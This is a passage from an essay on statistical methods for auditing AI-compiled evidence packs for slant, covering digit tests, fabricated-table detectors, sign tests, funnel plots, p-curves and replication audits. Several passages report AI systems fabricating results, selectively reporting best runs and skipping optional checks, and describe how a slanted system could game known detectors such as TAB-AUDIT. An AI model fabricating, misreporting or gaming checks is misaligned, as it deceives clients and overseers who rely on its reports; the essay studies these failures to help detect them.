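First-digit tests rely on Benford's law, which holds for many collections of numbers. The law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. *Benford's Law and First Letter of Word* (2017) illustrates the law with the populations of US counties. People who invent accounting figures sometimes don't know about the law, so a first-digit test may detect the fabrication.

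Benford's law works best for quantities that range over several powers of ten and have no built-in minimum or maximum. Much of the data institutions want doesn't meet these conditions. If employment rates in a set of regions all lie between 40% and 60%, nearly all of them begin with 4 or 5, so even genuine figures will badly fail a check against the law.

Suitable data can also raise false alarms if there is enough of it. *Benford's Law as a Distributional Prior for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) points out that the usual chi-square test tends to reject large samples over negligible departures from the law. Suppose 31.1% of figures begin with 1 instead of 30.1%, and the other digits are all slightly less common to compensate. With 1,000 figures, the chi-square statistic is about 0.5, below the threshold of 15.5 for rejection at the 5% level. With 100,000 figures, the same departure gives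 about 48.

AI may also invent numbers that look more natural than those a person invents. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that a large body of text used to train language models follows Benford's law, and that when models answer numerical questions wrongly, their first wrong digits favour small values even more strongly. These numbers might therefore pass a test that catches human fabricators, or fail it by favouring small digits too strongly.

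Last-digit tests instead use the fact that in precise measurements with several digits, the ten possible final digits should be about equally common. People tend to round quantities they report themselves, so more of those figures end in zero. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024) applies this reasoning to a retracted paper about car owners who reported their mileage to an insurer. Those who saw a statement about honesty before giving the figure had supposedly reported more driving than those who saw it afterwards.

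The first year's odometer readings often ended in zero, as one would expect, but the second year's did not. Readings rounded to the nearest hundred were over 100 times as common in the first year as in the second. The distances driven in between were also spread almost perfectly evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, although real mileage would have no sharp upper limit and a few drivers would have driven very far. The analysis concludes that the mileage data were very likely fabricated.

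Evenly spread digits were suspicious here, but they would be reassuring in readings from an automatic sensor. The auditor therefore has to know how the numbers were collected before choosing what to test for. This analysis also used the study's spreadsheet, which had thousands of rows, so it went beyond a forensic test in the strict sense. Forty rounded percentages in an evidence pack would be of little use for this kind of analysis.

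### Tests built for AI-written work

Newer tools look for signs that an AI invented the results. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) describes a detector for fabricated tables in papers on language technology. The detector uses GPT-2, a small, old language model, to measure how improbable a table's digits are compared with its headings and labels. Invented tables tend to combine conventional headings with atypical digits. They also repeat values more often, have tidier sequences and vary less in their number of decimal places. A standard classifier combines these signs into one score for each paper.

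The usual measure of such a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen fabricated paper above a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. TAB-AUDIT reached 0.987 on papers fabricated by GPT-4o, the model whose output it was built on, and 0.883 on papers fabricated by the later GPT-5.2. Three doctoral students who judged single tables by eye scored 0.66.

The fall from 0.987 to 0.883 matters a great deal to an auditor who wants few false alarms. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of genuine papers, the detector caught 93.3% of GPT-4o's fabrications but only 21.8% of GPT-5.2's. If GPT-5.2 had fabricated 50 papers in 1,000, the detector would catch about 11 of them and flag about 51 genuine ones, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2.

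Another weakness of the comparison is that all the genuine tables came from papers by humans and all the fabricated ones from papers by AI, so the detector may partly have learned how AI formats a table. When AI compiles an evidence pack, it formats the honest tables too. Until someone tests TAB-AUDIT on AI-written tables of real results, we don't know how many false alarms it would raise. Its developers recommend it only for deciding which papers to examine by hand.

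*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a method that needs the code as well as the paper, so using it partly means redoing the work. A coding agent extracts each reported result, compares the paper with the code and any stored logs, and runs the code if the answer is still unclear. The agent checked 6,978 claims across 144 AI-generated papers and classed 21.2% as fabricated. "Fabricated" here covers any conflict between what a paper reports and what its code does or produces, including plain programming errors.

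With Claude Code as its agent, FabScore flagged 144 fabrications in a sample of 30 papers, and experts confirmed 142 of them, a precision of 98.6%. The experts did not search for fabrications it had missed. In the same trial, FabScore raised more false alarms with Codex as its agent, but it also found 270 fabrications that the experts confirmed. The Claude Code version therefore seems to have missed at least 128, and the true fabrication rate may be well above 21.2%.

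FabScore's results also suggest that the figures alone reveal little. Of the 1,479 claims it classed as fabricated, Chen and colleagues attributed only about six to a mathematically impossible value, the kind of fault GRIM checks for. The largest group came from code that used simulated or fixed values in place of part of an experiment. Some of those numbers might also have failed a forensic test, but AI reviewers, which relied mainly on the text of the papers, missed over 85% of the fabrications FabScore found in conference submissions.

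Number checks can work very well when they have the raw data. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had AI writers attach a few lines of code to every number, so that a program could recompute it from the data after each edit. They planted errors that made each paper's own method look better. When the check ran automatically, it removed every planted error, even when the writer had instructions to keep its results favourable. When their main AI writer could choose whether to run the check, as many errors remained as with no check.

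Those planted errors were slanted, since they all favoured the same side, and recomputing the numbers was enough to find them. AI reviewers did much worse. When a paper contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, but reviewers lowered their scores by at most about 3 points out of 100.

### Slanted work that passes

PaperAnchor checks that a number follows from its code, but not that the code computes the right thing. In an example from Nguyen and Bagci, the code counts 14 data series where the sentence means 12 distinct ones, and the number still passes the check.

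The wage subsidy pack would also pass. Its estimate of 3.6 points follows correctly from the system's choices, the interval is correctly centred on that estimate, and rerunning the code would give the same figures. If the system had instead listed all ten studies and reported 3.6 as their plain average, any reader could have caught the error by calculating the average, which is 5.0.

Genuine numbers in the wrong place are a common problem in AI-written research. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these.

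Their own checker also tests whether the surrounding words point to the right source. Of the 85 claims it certified, people judged 78 to be traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so an auditor should not treat a missing certificate as a sign of error.

Even perfect tracing would miss selective reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Owen in which AI agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each data set, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Each submitted result could have come from a real run and matched its log exactly, yet little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that fell outside the task's rules.

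Forensic tests can even create a slant. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* used GRIM and statcheck to screen a meta-analysis of eight studies on whether depleted self-control leads to unethical behaviour. Removing the four studies with inconsistencies raised the average effect from 0.22 to 0.55, because three of the four had found negative effects. A compiling system slanted toward larger effects could adopt this screening rule and accurately describe it as quality control. An auditor should therefore ask for the result both with and without the flagged studies.

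Known tests are also easy to satisfy. Any figures that a system correctly computes from a complete data set will agree with one another, even if it invented the data. SPRITE can generate such data for almost any plausible mean and standard deviation. A system could also produce many versions of a table and keep the one that TAB-AUDIT scores as least suspicious. The dispute over what auditors need to see is partly about how far they should expect systems to anticipate tests in this way.

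The tests are worth running despite these weaknesses. They take little effort, and a client who runs them on every pack makes it riskier to slant a conclusion by altering a number. They can expose fabrication or carelessness, but passing them is evidence against slant only if the slant would have required altering the numbers. A system that can choose its studies and methods seldom needs to alter numbers to slant a conclusion.

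## The case for testing direction across many figures

An auditor cannot object to a single defensible choice just because it counts against the wage subsidy. With sixty defensible choices, the auditor can count how many favoured each side. On this view, slant is a property of the collection, because a separate justification for each choice does not explain why most of the choices favoured the same side.

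Company auditors in the United States already have to consider the direction of many figures together. Under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2810*, a reasonable accounting estimate is not ordinarily a misstatement. But if the estimates are each reasonable but all depart from the best-supported figures in the direction that raises earnings, the auditor has to evaluate whether management is biased. Another warning sign is selective correction, where management learns of errors in both directions and fixes only those whose correction raises earnings. A client could look for the same pattern in how a compiling system revises a draft.

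The standard also covers estimates that sit at one end of the reasonable range one year and at the other end the next. A compiling system whose results tend to suit the client could shift in the same way, favouring a subsidy in one pack and opposing one in the next. The numbers of calls for and against subsidies could then be equal. The auditor should therefore also record whether each call favoured what the client apparently wanted.

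The direction of errors can matter more than their number. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates three annotators labeling data for a study of a drug whose true effect is 1.0. The least accurate annotator made random errors, which shrank the estimated effect to about 0.62. The other two were more accurate, so a client who compared only error rates would have chosen one of them, but their errors were systematic and distorted the estimate more.

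### The sign test

Suppose the regional government has ten packs from the same system, each about a different employment programme. An auditor lists 60 judgement calls in which the system had two defensible options, one more favourable to the programme than the other. Compiling this list requires access to the working record or repeating some of the work, as the next section explains. In 41 of the 60 cases, the system chose the less favourable option.

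The sign test compares this split with the results of tossing a fair coin. The chance of 41 or more heads in 60 tosses is the sum of C(60, *k*)/2⁶⁰ for *k* from 41 to 60, which is about 0.003. Doubling it to allow for a lean in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.006. An even-handed system would produce a split this uneven in about one audit in 160.

Even a competent system will lean against the programmes if the less favourable option is the sounder one in most of these calls. To rule this out, the auditor can ask specialists to rate the options without telling them which side each one helps, and then count only the calls they consider evenly balanced. The auditor should also define the two sides before counting, since almost any set of 60 calls will lean one way on some question. The test also ignores the size of each call's effect, so 41 trivial calls could matter less than the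 other 19.

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent calls needed is approximately

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

where *p* is the share of calls that favour one side. A 70:30 lean takes about 47 calls, a 60:40 lean about 195 and a 55:45 lean about 780. Halving the lean roughly quadruples the number of calls. The forty-choice test described earlier needed slightly fewer because it looked for a lean in one direction only. A single pack will rarely contain enough calls to reveal anything subtler than a gross slant.

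### When sixty calls are worth eleven

The main objection is that these calls are not independent. In the wage subsidy pack, the system counted everyone who had dropped out as out of work, which lowered the estimate in all eight studies. Treating that one decision as eight would greatly overstate the evidence.

The correction is easy to derive. Score each call +1 if it helps the programme and −1 if it hurts. Let *v* be the variance of one score, and *r* the correlation between any two calls that follow the same rule. If *m* calls follow one rule, the variance of their sum is *mv* from the calls themselves plus *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* from the pairs, or *mv*(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) in total. If the rules are independent of one another, the average of all *n* calls has a variance of *v*(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *k* independent calls would have a variance of *v*/*k*. The two are equal when

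*k* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

and this *k* is the *effective sample size*. The same arithmetic applies to AI checkers that make the same mistakes, which a later section covers.

Suppose the 60 calls came from six rules, with ten calls under each and a correlation of *r* = 0.5 between calls under the same rule. If the system is even-handed, two calls under the same rule then go the same way three times out of four. The effective sample size is 60/5.5, or about 11. A split of 41 to 19 is therefore no stronger evidence of slant than a split of 8 to 3 among independent calls, and 11 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

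The auditor needs more rules, because collecting more packs under the same six would hardly help. With a hundred calls under each rule, the 600 calls would be equivalent to 11.9 independent ones, and no number of calls under six rules could raise that above 12. Detecting a 70:30 lean would take about 26 rules at ten calls each. If the auditor has only six rules and no good estimate of *r*, the safest approach is to count each rule as a single observation. The result would then be significant only if all six pointed the same way, which happens by chance about 3% of the time.

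The correction affects what the auditor can infer about the system, not how slanted the packs are. If one bad rule lowers every estimate by a tenth, ministers will receive ten estimates that are too low, whether or not the system tends to pick such rules. An auditor who finds such a rule should report it even when the sign test detects no slant.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Where a pack contains forecasts, the auditor can wait and see. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* includes comparison with later events among the ways to test an accounting estimate. With enough forecasts, the auditor can fit the line

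outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast + error

which economists call a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression. Good forecasts give an *a* near 0 and a *b* near 1. If growth forecasts give *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 1, growth comes in half a point below forecast at every level, which is a slant towards optimism.

Forecasts can fit poorly without being slanted. Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, and the forecasts average 2%. The outcomes also average 2%, because the high forecasts are too high, the low ones are too low, and the errors cancel. To detect a slant, the auditor should check whether outcomes are consistently above or consistently below the forecasts throughout the range.

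The simplest version of this test is to calculate the average error. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found that official forecasts of growth and budget balances in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, especially in booms and at a three-year horizon. De Rugy, in *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*, charts the average error in budget balance forecasts as 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

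An honest forecaster could produce the same pattern through bad luck. Much of this research covers 1999 to 2011, which includes a worldwide recession that few people foresaw. Forecast errors for countries hit by the same surprise are not independent, just as judgment calls that follow the same rule are not. If the errors in a given year had a correlation of 0.5, forecasts for 33 countries would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Some budget agencies also have to assume that governments will carry out their announced plans, which makes forecasts too optimistic when governments don't.

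An auditor can rule out bad luck by dropping the crisis years, or by comparing official forecasts with private ones for the same years. A private forecaster faces the same surprises but has less to gain from pleasing a finance minister. The auditor can correct for the assumption about policy by recalculating each forecast using the policies governments actually adopted.

It also helps to check whether the errors follow the incentive. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that most euro countries with deficits above the EU's limit of 3% of GDP forecast every year until the 2010 crisis that their future deficits would be below it. Bad luck doesn't explain why the forecasts kept falling on the permitted side of the limit. In Chile, where independent panels estimate the long-run trends behind the budget, Frankel found no over-optimism even in booms. But Chile is only one country, and high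 prices for copper, its main export, may have made its forecasts look better.

The main drawback for AI evidence packs is the delay. Official forecasts were most optimistic when they looked three years ahead, and by the time an auditor could measure such optimism in a pack, the client would probably have replaced the system. Asking the system to forecast past years instead would be quicker, but it may have learned the outcomes in training.

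### Funnel plots

A system can also slant a pack by choosing which studies to include. *A Note on Cherry-Picking in Meta-Analyses* (Yoneoka and Rieck, 2023) illustrates this with trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack. Seven early trials together gave an odds ratio of 2.22 in magnesium's favour (95% interval 1.40 to 3.53), while all 16 trials gave 0.99 (0.94 to 1.06), which is no effect. The seven came from an early review and were not cherry-picked, but a slanted system could choose to cite only those.

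A funnel plot can reveal this kind of selection. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues explain in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* that the plot shows each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies vary more by chance, so the points should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, the plot will have a gap in one bottom corner. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry by regressing the effects on their standard errors.

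The magnesium trials produce a lopsided funnel plot, and the result depends on how the analyst weights them. A fixed-effect analysis, which assumes the true effect is the same in every trial, gives 90% of the weight to ISIS-4, a very large trial that found no benefit, and so shows no benefit overall. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary and weights the trials more equally, so the small trials dominate and magnesium appears to work. The compiling system faced a similar choice of weights in the wage subsidy pack.

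Sterne and colleagues doubt that unpublished trials fully explain the asymmetry, because many of the small trials that favoured magnesium had statistically non-significant results, the kind that usually go unpublished. Flaws in the small trials could also have produced the pattern, as could the wider use of aspirin and other treatments by the time of the larger ones. More generally, small trials may enrol sicker patients who benefit more, or deliver a treatment more carefully. *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments* shows that the choice of effect measure can also distort the plot. An auditor can rule out that artefact by plotting effects against sample size instead of standard error.

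Journals publish positive results more often than null ones, which can also slant a summary even when its compiler is unbiased. *When More Evidence Hurts* (2026) describes how this affects AI systems that search the biomedical literature. On questions where the treatment had no effect, language models working from memory were right 42.9% of the time, while a standard system that also retrieved documents was right only 31.4% of the time. A more thorough search can therefore make a summary more one-sided.

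An auditor can separate the compiling system's choices from those of journals by drawing one funnel plot for the studies in the pack and another for all eligible studies. A gap in both probably comes from the literature, while a gap in the pack's plot alone comes from the system's search or exclusions. Journals rarely reject studies for having favourable, significant results, so if such studies are missing, the system's selection deserves a closer look.

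*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar comparison for AI research agents. The method predicts which way each available document points, then corrects the average for the whole pool using the logged probability that the agent would select each document. It requires detailed search logs, and it cannot reveal a slant in the pool itself, such as one caused by the two paywalled studies missing from the subsidy pack.

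Funnel tests also need many studies. Sterne and colleagues advise against using them with fewer than ten, and the subsidy pack had eight. Even with more studies, the tests often miss real asymmetry.

Some selections of studies barely change the average estimate but still change the conclusion. Yoneoka and Rieck pooled nine trials of St John's wort for depression and found an odds ratio of 1.47 (1.07 to 2.02) in its favour. When they kept only the trials that used one definition of recovery, the odds ratio was almost the same, at 1.46, but the interval widened to 0.75 to 2.82, so it included 1 (no effect). A system slanted towards a negative verdict could discard enough studies to make the result inconclusive, and neither a funnel plot nor a sign test on the estimates would be likely to catch it.

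An auditor can also check which results a review chose from each study. A single trial may report several scales and time points that a reviewer could legitimately use. *Investigation of Risk Of Bias due to Unreported and SelecTively included results*, the protocol for a study of nutrition reviews, describes a Potential Bias Index for measuring this choice. The researchers order all the eligible results in each study by size and direction, find the position of the one the review used, and take a weighted average of the positions across studies. If the choices were random, the average would be near the middle. A sensible rule such as "always use the longest follow-up" would also move the index away from the middle if effects fade over time, so the auditor should check whether anyone wrote the rule down before seeing the results.

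### P-curves

A p-curve is meant to show whether selective reporting could account for a set of significant findings. The analyst keeps only the results with *p* < .05. If there is no real effect and no p-hacking, these p-values should be evenly spread between 0 and .05, with a fifth of them below .01. A real effect shifts them towards zero. If each study had 80% power, about 74% of the significant results would fall below .01. P-hacking tends to produce p-values just under .05, because people stop trying new analyses once they get a significant result.

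To combine the results, the analyst divides each p-value by .05, converts it to a z-score, adds the z-scores and divides the sum by the square root of the number of scores. The test is demanding enough that five studies that each report *p* = .01 give a combined p-value as high as .03.

The best-known application of p-curve concerned "power posing", the claim that an expansive posture makes people bolder and changes their hormone levels. Simmons and Simonsohn ran a p-curve on 34 studies and found the evidence lacking, as recounted in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025). Cuddy, Schultz and Fosse then analysed 55 studies, including the same 34, and found clear evidence for an effect.

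Morey and Davis-Stober recommend against using p-curve tests at all, partly because a stronger result in one study can weaken the combined evidence. The test excludes a study with *p* = .051 but includes it at *p* = .049, where it counts against the effect. Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepts that this can happen but argues that it seldom matters. When he lowered every p-value in his simulated sets by .001, the combined result got weaker in at most 2.8% of the sets.

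P-curve's estimates of statistical power are also disputed. According to Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026), which favours a rival method, p-curve implied that 91% of the replications in a large psychology project should have succeeded, but 36% did. The blog attributes the gap to variation in power between studies, while Simonsohn attributes it to a few studies with extremely high power and reports that p-curve otherwise handles variation well.

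Simonsohn's simulations are fairly persuasive on how rarely the combined test goes wrong, but they don't resolve the problem that power posing exposed, which is that whoever chooses the studies can largely determine the p-curve. An auditor who runs one on the studies in an evidence pack is relying on the selection that needs checking. P-curves also exclude nonsignificant results, so they can't detect a slant towards finding no effect, like the one in the wage subsidy pack.

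A suspicious p-curve can also have innocent causes. Small studies of a real but weak effect give a nearly flat curve, and some cautious reporting practices can produce a cluster just below .05. An auditor can check whether the studies were large enough to detect a plausible effect, and repeat the analysis using only each study's preregistered main outcome. The auditor can also drop the highest p-values one at a time to see whether the result depends on a single study, which Simonsohn's online tool does automatically.

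### Measures the compiler does not control

The last approach compares reported figures with a measure that their compiler could not influence. In Argentina, for example, the economist Alberto Cavallo used online retailers' prices to expose the manipulation of official inflation figures.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, applied this idea to economic growth, using satellite measurements of light at night. Brighter nights generally accompany a larger economy, and a government can't easily fake them. His basic model, set out in an earlier draft, is

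ln(GDP) = *β* ln(lights) + *γ* autocracy + *δ* (ln(lights) × autocracy) + country and year effects

If *δ* is positive, the same growth in light comes with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez found a positive *δ* in data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* gives the example of a government that reports true growth of 2% as 2.7%.

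The obvious innocent explanation for Martinez's result is that light and output are related differently in autocracies. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) shows that the relationship varies, at least within countries, with the size of the area, between cities and countryside, over time and between satellites. In the United States, light has been falling while GDP grows. The satellites described in the paper pass over at about 1:30 or 3 in the morning, so they miss most evening activity and mainly detect newly lit areas. The paper did not test Martinez's result, but a difference in lighting between democracies and autocracies could look like manipulation.

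Martinez dealt with this in two ways. First, the earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), allowed for differences in industry, urbanization, access to electricity and statistical capacity, and the gap remained. Second, he checked whether the gap varied with motive and opportunity. It was larger before elections and in years of low growth. Among poor countries that had initially qualified for a World Bank aid programme, it appeared only after their income passed the eligibility limit, when they no longer had a reason to look poor. The gap appeared in government spending and investment, which rely on the government's own figures, but not in exports or imports, which trading partners also record.

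Faulty light data would be unlikely to produce that combination. A country does not change its street lighting because it loses aid, and poor measurement wouldn't specifically affect the parts of GDP that outsiders can't check. The 35% figure is less certain because it depends on the exact relationship between light and output.

An auditor could do something similar with evidence packs, for instance by comparing their employment figures with social insurance records that the compiling system had no access to. Those records would have faults too, perhaps omitting the self-employed, but the same faults should affect every comparison. If the packs differ from the records only when the client has a stake in the answer, and mostly in figures the client couldn't easily check, faults in the records probably don't explain the differences.

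## The case for redoing the work

Few evidence packs can be checked against an outside measure as convenient as social insurance records. Without one, an auditor can redo the work and compare the two results. A replication audit can detect slant even when every number in the pack is genuine, because it doesn't depend on the slant leaving a recognizable pattern in the finished figures. It can also measure the slant. A sign test might suggest that a system's choices count against wage subsidies, but redoing the work can show that those choices lowered the estimate by a full point.

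An auditor can choose between four depths, which expose different kinds of slant:

| What the auditor does | Slant this can expose | Result for the wage subsidy pack |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the system's own code | Figures altered between the code and the pack | 3.6 points again |
| Rebuilds the analysis from its description | Cleaning and analysis choices that the description omits | 4.0, if the pack doesn't say how it treated dropouts |
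| Extracts the facts from the sources again | Sources misread, adjusted or misreported | The eight studies' own estimates average 4.6, not 4.1 |
| Repeats the search | Missing studies | Two more studies, with an average of 6.6 |

The cleaning rule shrank every effect by a tenth. An analyst who left out the dropouts would undo this and get 3.6/0.9 = 4.0, exactly the break-even figure. If the pack describes the rule, the analyst will follow it and get 3.6. However much of the work the auditor redoes, they still have to compare the summary's verdict with the interval.

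### Rerunning the code

Rerunning the code takes the least effort, and much of it can now be automated. *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (Lakens, 2026) describes a tool that does this without AI. The tool looks for common faults such as missing files, broken file paths and values that the shared code never computes, and it tries to match the results in a manuscript to the code's output.

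In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used AI to coordinate attempts to rerun 384 studies from three leading political science journals, while ordinary programs did all the calculations. They compared the coefficients in each paper's regression tables with the code's output, rounded to the same number of decimal places. Only 251 studies had accessible data and code, but in 237 of those (94.4%) every coefficient matched. Xu and Yang estimate that the share of papers anyone could fully reproduce rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted transparency policies to 79.8% afterwards. A client who makes data and code a condition of payment could expect a similar benefit.

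Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used a stricter count than Xu and Yang and got a much worse result. They ran an AI workflow on 4,452 sets of published data and code, and it flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendix for 3,460 of them (78%). Xu and Yang checked only point estimates in the main regression tables, which probably explains much of the difference. The 78% figure includes every article with at least one discrepancy, so it doesn't show how many of the discrepancies matter or which way they lean.

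A rerun can succeed without testing much, for instance when a script rebuilds a table from saved results instead of calculating them. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers. Of the 48 successful checks, 3 still called for clarification or repair by the authors, while 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks called for neither. A failed rerun can have an acceptable reason, such as private data or an experiment that takes too long to repeat.

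A successful rerun is also weak evidence that anyone has looked for mistakes. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, find coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead, without reading the article, data or code themselves.

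| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 |
| People assisted by ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT leading | 37% | 0.23 |

The 37% is out of date, because the trial took place in 2024 with models such as GPT-4o. More recently, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code got 93.4% right and Codex 62.1%. The trial's more instructive result is that the first two kinds of team reproduced findings about equally often, but those with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors. A client who compared only reproduction rates would have judged the two equally good at auditing.

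Even a perfect rerun of the wage subsidy pack gives 3.6, and a client who takes "fully reproducible" to mean "balanced" will trust the pack more for no good reason.

### Rebuilding the analysis

Someone who redoes an analysis from only the data and a description of the method can't inherit choices that the description leaves out. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI redo the analyses in 48 social science papers this way, using papers whose results people had already reproduced. One model extracted each paper's methods and copied its tables with the numbers blanked out. An agent then wrote new code to fill in the blanks, without access to the paper, its results or the original code. For the three best agents, over 85% of the new coefficients had the same sign as the originals, and over 70% fell within the original 95% confidence intervals.

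An auditor can't treat every disagreement as slant. If 15% of signs differ, a pack of 20 coefficients compiled without slant will have three reversed signs on average, though some may belong to coefficients so close to zero that the sign means little. Kohler and colleagues traced most of the errors to incomplete descriptions in the papers and fewer to the agents.

Incomplete descriptions give the auditor useful leads. When a rebuilt result differs from the original, the auditor can search the original code for the undescribed step and record whether it raised or lowered the estimate. With enough packs, the auditor can apply the sign test to the recorded directions.

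Rebuilding also depends on the original data still being available. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had an agent rebuild 2,190 claims from 20 studies of a US cancer registry. The agent reproduced 77.4% of them. A numerical claim counted as reproduced if the agent's result was within 5% of the published value. Problems with the data accounted for 60% of the failures, and the agent's own errors for 11%. For example, the registry had dropped Detroit from its newer releases, so nobody could reconstruct some of the original patient groups exactly. A compiling system should therefore save a copy of the data it used.

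People who rebuild an analysis often make different choices. In Brodeur and colleagues' *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), teams of researchers reanalysed 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Using the original materials, they reproduced about 85% of the results. When they made other reasonable choices, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. That share fell to 45% when the teams changed how they measured the outcome. About 7% of all reanalyses reversed the direction of the effect.

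About 14% of the estimates went from significant to nonsignificant, and only 3% went the other way. The published results also bunched just above the threshold for significance, which suggests that authors or journals had favoured significant results. The teams may have enjoyed overturning findings, but that can't explain the bunching. An auditor can likewise compare how many reanalyses move a system's results in each direction.

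### Correcting an estimate from a random sample

Someone who rebuilds an analysis takes the coded data as given. Checking the coding requires going back to the sources, though a random sample of them is often enough.

Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 responses to a consultation on a reform, and the compiling system codes 62% of them as favourable. Auditors draw 400 at random and have people code them without seeing the system's labels. The people disagree with the system on 52 responses. In 40 of these, the system had called an unfavourable response favourable, and in 12 it had done the reverse. The system therefore overstated support in the sample by (40 − 12)/400, or 7 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is

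62% − 7% = 55%

The margin of error comes from scoring each response in the sample +1 if the system wrongly called it favourable, −1 if it wrongly called it unfavourable, and 0 if the people agreed with the system. The average score is 0.07 and the variance is 52/400 − 0.07², or about 0.125. The standard error is √(0.125/400), or about 0.018, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. The 62% adds no uncertainty because the system coded every response.

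If the 52 errors had split 26 to 26, the system would have been wrong just as often, but the estimate would have stayed at 62%. An accuracy rate of 87% therefore does not show whether the system is slanted. A system with no slant would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 12 in only about one in 8,000 audits, according to the sign test, if the errors are independent.

The correction is a simple case of *prediction-powered inference*, which combines machine labels for every item with trusted labels for a random sample. The same idea works for regression coefficients and many other statistics. If the auditors had used only the 400 human labels, the margin of error would have been 4.9 points. To reduce it to 3.5 with human labels alone, they would have needed people to code about 790 responses.

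If the sample is random and the human labels are right, the correction removes the system's bias however poor its labels are, though poor labels make the result less precise. If the human labels had differed from the system's on more than about a quarter of the responses, the auditors would have done better to use the human labels alone. The auditors also can't save effort by rechecking only the responses the system marked as doubtful, because errors among those may be biased differently from errors among the rest.

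### Labels that change the conclusion

Many analyses use such labels to compare groups, and errors that lean differently in each group can create a false difference or hide a real one. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even the most capable models' labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, judged against human labels.

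An analyst who wanted a particular answer could have chosen among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt to get it. That choice could have produced a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real one. It could also have hidden 98.1% of the real effects, or reversed 68.3% of them. These figures assume that the analyst tries every option and keeps the most convenient, but each option looks reasonable by itself. Baumann and colleagues say that it is virtually impossible to tell such manipulation from honest work afterwards.

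Without manipulation, the models missed real effects more often than they reported false ones. Poor labelling could therefore slant a system's packs towards "no evidence of an effect", which suits opponents of a subsidy and manufacturers accused of causing harm. Newer models probably label more accurately, but that may help less than expected, because model performance explained only 8% of the variation in risk that the researchers could account for. The strongest predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close the result was to the significance threshold.

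Human labels alone protected well against false positives. With just 100 of them, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers pooled human and machine labels without a correction. Two correction methods related to the one above brought false positives down to the intended rate, but the share of real effects they missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. An auditor who corrects the labels and then reports only "not significant" may replace one slant with another. It is safer to report the corrected estimate with its interval, as in the consultation example.

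### Repeating the search

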